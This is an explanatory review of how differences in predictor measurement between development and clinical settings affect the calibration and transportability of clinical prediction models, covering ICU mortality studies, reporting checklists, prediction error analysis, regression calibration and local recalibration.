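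A model like this could fail at a hospital that sends its emergency patients to a different scanner, even if the patients and the image quality are the same. The study did not test this directly, because it never tried the network at another hospital. It also covers only one network from 2019, trained on images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, of which only 572 showed a fracture. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same check on a model by Gale and colleagues, which first zoomed in on the hip joint and kept a much higher resolution. Its c-statistic was 0.99 both before and after matching, although fewer variables were available for matching.

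### Intensive care in 2026

Hospital records also show when and how often staff measure something. A nurse who is worried about a patient checks blood pressure more often, so the number of readings can predict death even without their values. In the October 2026 preprint *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike tested whether this kind of information transfers between hospitals. Pike cites Pajouheshnia and colleagues on how hard it is to interpret a validation when patients and measurements change at once.

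The models use data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death in hospital. A basic version uses mainly the latest value of each measurement. A trajectory version adds trends and variability, and a third version adds the timing and frequency of the measurements. Pike trained all three on 7,762 patients from one institution and applied them unchanged to 21,682 later patients there and to 43,878 patients in 204 other hospitals.

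Adding trajectories raised the c-statistic from 0.849 to 0.870 at the original institution and from 0.790 to 0.819 in the other hospitals. Adding timing and frequency raised it further at the original institution, to 0.876, but lowered it to 0.818 in the other hospitals. When each hospital had equal weight, the model with timing and frequency performed slightly but significantly worse in the other hospitals than the model without them. However, models trained on many hospitals still benefited from timing and frequency when Pike tested them at the single institution, even with a training set of only 7,762 patients. Pike suggests that this was because their training data covered a wider range of measurement practices.

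Like any external validation, these comparisons mix changes in patients with changes in measurement. Pike therefore also removed measurements from the records of the same patients, a design close to that of the 2020 study. The main measure was log loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. Lower is better, and the trajectory model scored 0.294 in the other hospitals. Compared with deleting the same number of measurements at random, deleting those from the last 12 hours raised the log loss by 0.007 for the trajectory model and by 0.032 for the model that also used timing and frequency.

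A further experiment again compared transporting a model with refitting it. Among models trained on the many hospitals, the version with timing and frequency was better by 0.004 on complete records than the version without them. When Pike kept only a quarter of the measurements, it was worse by 0.005, but after retraining on equally sparse records it was again better by 0.004. Sparse records still contained useful information about timing, but a model trained on complete records predicted poorly from it. The retrained model did worse on complete records, so neither version suited both conditions. Adjusting the original model's intercept and slope without retraining it restored the advantage when half of the measurements remained, but not clearly when only a quarter did.

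Pike cites two other studies from 2026 with compatible findings. Yamamoto and colleagues found that features of this kind make models that predict death from sepsis less transportable, and Zou and colleagues found that they add little to trajectories when predicting acute kidney injury.

The deletions in Pike's experiments were artificial. In real hospitals, staff decide what to measure partly by how ill the patient is, so missing readings are not spread as neatly. The comparison between hospitals may also understate the problem, because Pike removed predictors that were hard to compare, and a hospital that adopts a finished model cannot do that. Before starting, Pike left out the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard score for consciousness, because the databases recorded and coded it too differently. Pike also dropped ventilation status from the models for the other hospitals because no comparable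 definition was available.

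## Preventing, anticipating and correcting the problem

The surest remedy is to prevent differences in measurement. In their 2019 paper, Luijken and colleagues advise researchers to derive and validate a model with the kind of measurements that clinics will use, even if more exact ones are available. If a study protocol minimizes measurement error, clinics will probably not match its precision, and the model's predictions will then be too extreme. In their 2020 paper, Luijken and colleagues add that clinics should measure each predictor as the researchers did.

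This advice rules out some convenient datasets. Staff in clinical trials measure patients carefully, so if researchers derive a model from ordinary clinical readings and validate it on trial data, the c-statistic may be higher than it will be in clinics, while the predicted risks are too close to the average. Routine care records, by contrast, combine the readings of many clinicians and devices, so they may contain more noise than the readings of any single clinic, which can make a model look worse than it would in practice.

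Van Calster and colleagues describe how much clinicians can differ on a yes-or-no question. Forty clinicians in 19 hospitals examined 2,407 patients with an ovarian tumor, and the share of patients who reported using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% across clinicians. About a fifth of the variation in this predictor came from differences between clinicians. A later survey showed that clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and that clinicians disagreed about what counts as hormonal therapy.

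The timing of measurement matters too. In *Prognosis research ideally should measure time-varying predictors at their intended moment of use*, Whittle, Royle and colleagues (2017) urge caution with models whose developers measured a time-varying predictor at a different time, or by a different method, than clinicians will when they use the model. They demonstrated the problem for only one predictor and could not separate the effect of timing from that of method.

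Under the advice to match clinical practice, a hospital can still replace a poor test with a better one if it also gets a refitted model. But clinics differ from each other, so no derivation study can match them all. Van Calster and colleagues recommend standardizing how predictors are defined and measured during development, but this helps only if clinics then adopt the same standard.

Developers can also leave out a predictor that is not transportable. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) attributes a strict version of this rule to Bellamy and colleagues, who would exclude any predictor whose association with the outcome is specific to one site. This is easy when the predictor is a column in a table, but much harder with a neural network like the one for hip fractures, which could identify the scanner from the image.

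### What researchers should report

Others can match a measurement procedure only if the developers described it. According to the 2019 paper, a 2018 systematic review by Whittle and colleagues found that many prediction studies did not acknowledge measurement error. Reporting standards have since become more explicit, and van Smeden helped write the two main ones.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), which van Smeden co-authored, sets out a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. Researchers should define every predictor, including how and when they measured it, and describe the assessors' qualifications if the measurement is subjective. They should identify any differences in predictors between the development and evaluation data. Developers should also explain how users ought to handle missing or poor-quality predictor values.

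Another item requires comparing the distributions of important predictors in the two datasets, but readers can tell only from the written description whether the patients or the measurements differ. The checklist covers only reporting, so a study can comply with it fully and still use unsuitable measurements.

Judging the measurements is the purpose of a companion tool by Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, with van Smeden as last author. Its users answer four questions about predictors:

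- Did the researchers define and assess them in a similar way for all participants?
- Did they preprocess them in a similar way for all participants?
- Did they assess them without knowing the outcome?
- Will the predictors be available when clinicians want to use the model?

The third question addresses one source of differential error. Users assess differences between the study and the clinic separately from the four questions, under "applicability", where they rate their concern that the definition, preprocessing, assessment or timing of the predictors does not match the intended use. A study that weighed everyone on an excellent scale could therefore do well on the four questions and still raise high concern for a clinic that relies on self-reported weight. The rating is only low, high or unclear, so the clinic cannot use it to work out how wrong the predicted risks would be.

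### Estimating the effect in advance

In 2022, Luijken and colleagues, this time without van Smeden, proposed quantitative prediction error analysis, a way to estimate the effect of measurement differences before a model is used in the clinic. It resembles methods that epidemiologists use to estimate how much a known flaw could have biased a study of causes.

They first simulated a million patients to see how a change in measurement affects models that predict the time until an event. The patterns were familiar, with noise lowering the AUC from 0.74 to as little as 0.58 and the average predicted risk being wrong in every scenario where measurement changed.

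Their clinical example is a model that Zhang and colleagues derived from 11,564 adults in rural China. It predicts the six-year risk of type 2 diabetes from age, body mass index (BMI), triglycerides and fasting blood glucose. The validation data came from 15,464 people who attended medical examinations at a Japanese hospital, 192 of whom developed diabetes within six years. The analysis has seven steps:

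1. State exactly what the model should predict, for whom, and from which measurements. Here, clinics would calculate BMI from self-reported height and weight.
2. Compare the measurements in the validation data with those in practice. The researchers assumed that hospital staff had used a scale and a measuring tape.
3. Choose one predictor that clinics will measure differently, in this case BMI.
4. Write down how the two measurements are related. The researchers used the equation from the 2019 paper: BMI in practice = ψ + θ × measured BMI + ε.
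5. Search the literature for plausible values. Studies that compared measured with self-reported BMI suggested a ψ between −1 and 0, a θ between 0.9 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 1.5.
6. Use these values to simulate a self-reported BMI for everyone in the validation data, and apply the model unchanged.
7. Report how much the performance changes.

The model had predicted about twice as many diabetes cases as occurred (an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.47), so the researchers reset its baseline risk before the analysis, which brought the ratio to 1.02. The simulated self-reports had little effect on discrimination and overall accuracy. Calibration got worse as the two versions of BMI diverged, and the researchers concluded that the model would probably overestimate risk, in extreme cases by a factor of about 1.5. Because the average predicted risk was only around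 1%, they thought that clinical decisions were unlikely to change and that a new study to refit the model was probably not worthwhile.

The direction of this result is puzzling. With a ψ of −1 and a θ of 0.9, a person with a measured BMI of 25 would report 21.5. If a higher BMI raises the predicted risk, as one would expect for diabetes, under-reporting should make the model underestimate risk. This would be consistent with the paper's simulations, in which readings that were too high led to overestimation.

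Noise raises the average predicted risk of an uncommon disease, but not nearly enough to explain a large overestimation. For noise alone to raise the average risk by half, each extra BMI point would have to increase a person's risk by about 80%. Luijken and colleagues remark that the effect depends on whether the software centers the linear predictor by subtracting its average in the data. Centering on the new readings would cancel a shift that everyone shares, so it could hide an underestimation but would not produce a large overestimation.

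A factor of 1.5 would make sense in the opposite direction. If each BMI point increases the risk by about 12%, under-reporting by 3.5 points lowers the predicted risk by a third, making the actual risk 1.5 times the predicted risk. The researchers may have read the ratio the wrong way round, since their methods section defines it as observed divided by predicted survival, while their results treat it as a ratio of risks. This is a guess, and the reported direction remains unexplained. The direction matters to a clinic because overestimating risk leads to unnecessary follow-up, while underestimating it leads to missed patients.

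The procedure is sound and takes little work, but its results are only as good as the values found in step 5. If no published study has compared the two measurements, Luijken and colleagues suggest taking both in a group of people from the intended setting, which is probably less work than a full validation study there. So far the method handles only one predictor at a time, and only when its errors do not depend on the outcome and the clinic's readings are noisier than the validation data. In the diabetes example, fasting glucose could also differ between settings, because people vary in how strictly they follow fasting instructions.

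### Correcting for measurement error

Luijken and colleagues argued in 2019 and 2020 that the many statistical methods for correcting measurement error would rarely solve this problem. The methods need data on both versions of the predictor, and researchers would need individual records from both the derivation and the validation study. Even then, they could hardly separate differences in measurement from other differences between the datasets.

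Correcting for measurement error can also make predictions worse. The correction is usually meant to recover the coefficient for the exact measurement, which is the wrong coefficient for a clinic that keeps using noisy readings.

However, a hospital can correct its readings instead of the model. Regression calibration, a common method, replaces each error-prone reading with the average exact value among people with that reading. Suppose the hospital with the noisy test in the worked example uses x − 0.5, the model for precise readings. The best straight-line estimate of x from a noisy reading w is 0.56w + 0.22. Entering this estimate into the model instead of w raises the calibration slope from 0.5 to 0.9. The slope is still slightly below the ideal value of 1, but the correction requires no outcome data from the hospital.

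The hospital still has to learn the conversion from patients who have had both tests, and these patients may be somewhere else. In *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design*, Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2025) examine whether such a conversion carries over. They distinguish the process that produces the error, which may well be the same in two studies, from the conversion back to the exact value, which also depends on who the patients are. In the earlier example of the crude scale, a reading 10 kg above the average means a true weight about 8 kg above it. If the true weights varied only half as much, the same reading on the same scale would mean a true weight 5 kg above the average. Li and colleagues therefore estimate the error process from the outside study and everything else from the main study.

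Li, Spiegelman and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about the ordinary method in *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction*. They assume that the error process is the same in the main study and the outside study. The correction then carries over if the true values have the same variance in both, after accounting for the other variables in the model, even if their averages and the shape of their distribution differ. If the variances differ, a borrowed correction is still usually less biased than none. In one simulated setting, the true values had 1.5 times as much variance in the outside study as in the main one. By their formula, the corrected estimate would be about 80% of the true effect, compared with 41% without correction.

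Both papers concern the effect of an exposure, such as diet or physical activity, on an outcome, and neither tests predicted risks. They support the warning that a correction may not transport, but they also weaken the case for dismissing correction altogether. A direct comparison of corrected and uncorrected prediction models in a new setting is still missing, and Luijken and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that their simulations did not include one.

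### Recalibration on local data

If a hospital has outcomes for its own patients, it can adjust the model without knowing why the predictions are wrong. It fits the regression that defines the calibration slope, a + b × lp, and uses the result as its new linear predictor. In the worked example, the hospital with the noisy test would find a = 0 and b = 0.5. This turns w − 0.5 into 0.5w − 0.25, which is the correct model for its readings. The AUC stays at 0.69, since recalibration does not change the order of the patients or remove the noise.

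With several predictors, this repair is usually incomplete. The slope b multiplies every coefficient by the same number, even if only one predictor has changed. Suppose the model has two predictors, each with a mean of 1 in cases and 0 in noncases and a variance of 1 in both groups. They are independent within each group, and half of the patients are cases. The correct model is then x₁ + x₂ − 1. If the second hospital measures only the first predictor with extra noise, again with a variance of 1, the correct model there is

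logit(π) = 0.5w₁ + x₂ − 0.75

Recalibration gives a b of two-thirds, a compromise between the 0.5 that the first coefficient needs and the 1 that the second one needs:

logit(π) = 0.67w₁ + 0.67x₂ − 0.67

The recalibrated model predicts a risk of 79% for a patient with a noisy reading of 3 and a second predictor of 0, and the same risk for a patient with the values reversed. Their correct risks are 68% and 90%, respectively. The model gives the noisy predictor too much weight and the precise one too little. Its calibration slope is still 1 and its calibration-in-the-large is 0, because the overestimates and underestimates balance out among patients with the same predicted risk. Its AUC is 0.79, slightly below the correct model's 0.81.

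A new intercept fully corrects a constant shift in one predictor, because the shift changes every patient's linear predictor by the same amount. Noise or rescaling requires a new coefficient for the affected predictor. If the predictors are correlated, the other coefficients may also have to change, since the other predictors can supply some of the information that the noise has obscured. Estimating each extra coefficient requires more data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group just to validate a model, and a small hospital may need years to collect that many.

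### "No such thing as a validated prediction model"

Recalibration also has to be repeated when the measurements change again. Van Calster and colleagues, including van Smeden, argued in 2023 against calling any model "validated", because patient populations vary, measurement procedures vary, and both change over time. A successful external validation therefore shows only that the model worked in one place, in one period and with one set of measurements.

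They extend the second reason from instruments to human judgment. The Wells score, which estimates the probability of a blood clot in the lungs, includes the physician's opinion on whether another diagnosis is less likely. In one study, agreement between physicians on this item had a kappa of only 0.50, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Physicians in the same hospital can therefore enter different values into the formula for the same patient.

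To support the third reason, they cite data on 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average risk predicted by EuroSCORE rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The c-statistic showed no systematic decline. Changes in patients and in surgical care probably explain much of the widening gap between predicted and actual mortality, so the data are better evidence that calibration can drift unnoticed than that changes in measurement caused the drift.

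Arguably, no finite number of tests can guarantee that a prediction model will work in the next hospital. Van Calster and colleagues partly concede this, since they would find good results from tens of locations "important and reassuring" but not a guarantee. In practice, they object to treating one favorable study as permanent proof that a model is valid. Some researchers declare a model valid because its c-statistic exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, a criterion that ignores calibration. Some journals require an external validation in every paper on a new model, which may encourage authors to report only a setting where the model did well.

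Van Smeden and his colleagues want researchers to develop fewer new models and test promising ones more thoroughly. Developers should use data from several centers and leave out each center in turn to see how much performance varies. They should also study how much measurements differ between the people who take them, and consider including the type of center as a predictor. Hospitals should validate a model locally before using it, then monitor it and update it when calibration deteriorates.

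The argument has already influenced the field's vocabulary. In the TRIPOD+AI statement, Collins and colleagues repeat the title of the 2023 paper almost word for word and write "evaluation" where earlier guidance used "validation". Van Calster, Wynants and van Smeden co-authored both publications, so the statement is not independent support for the argument.
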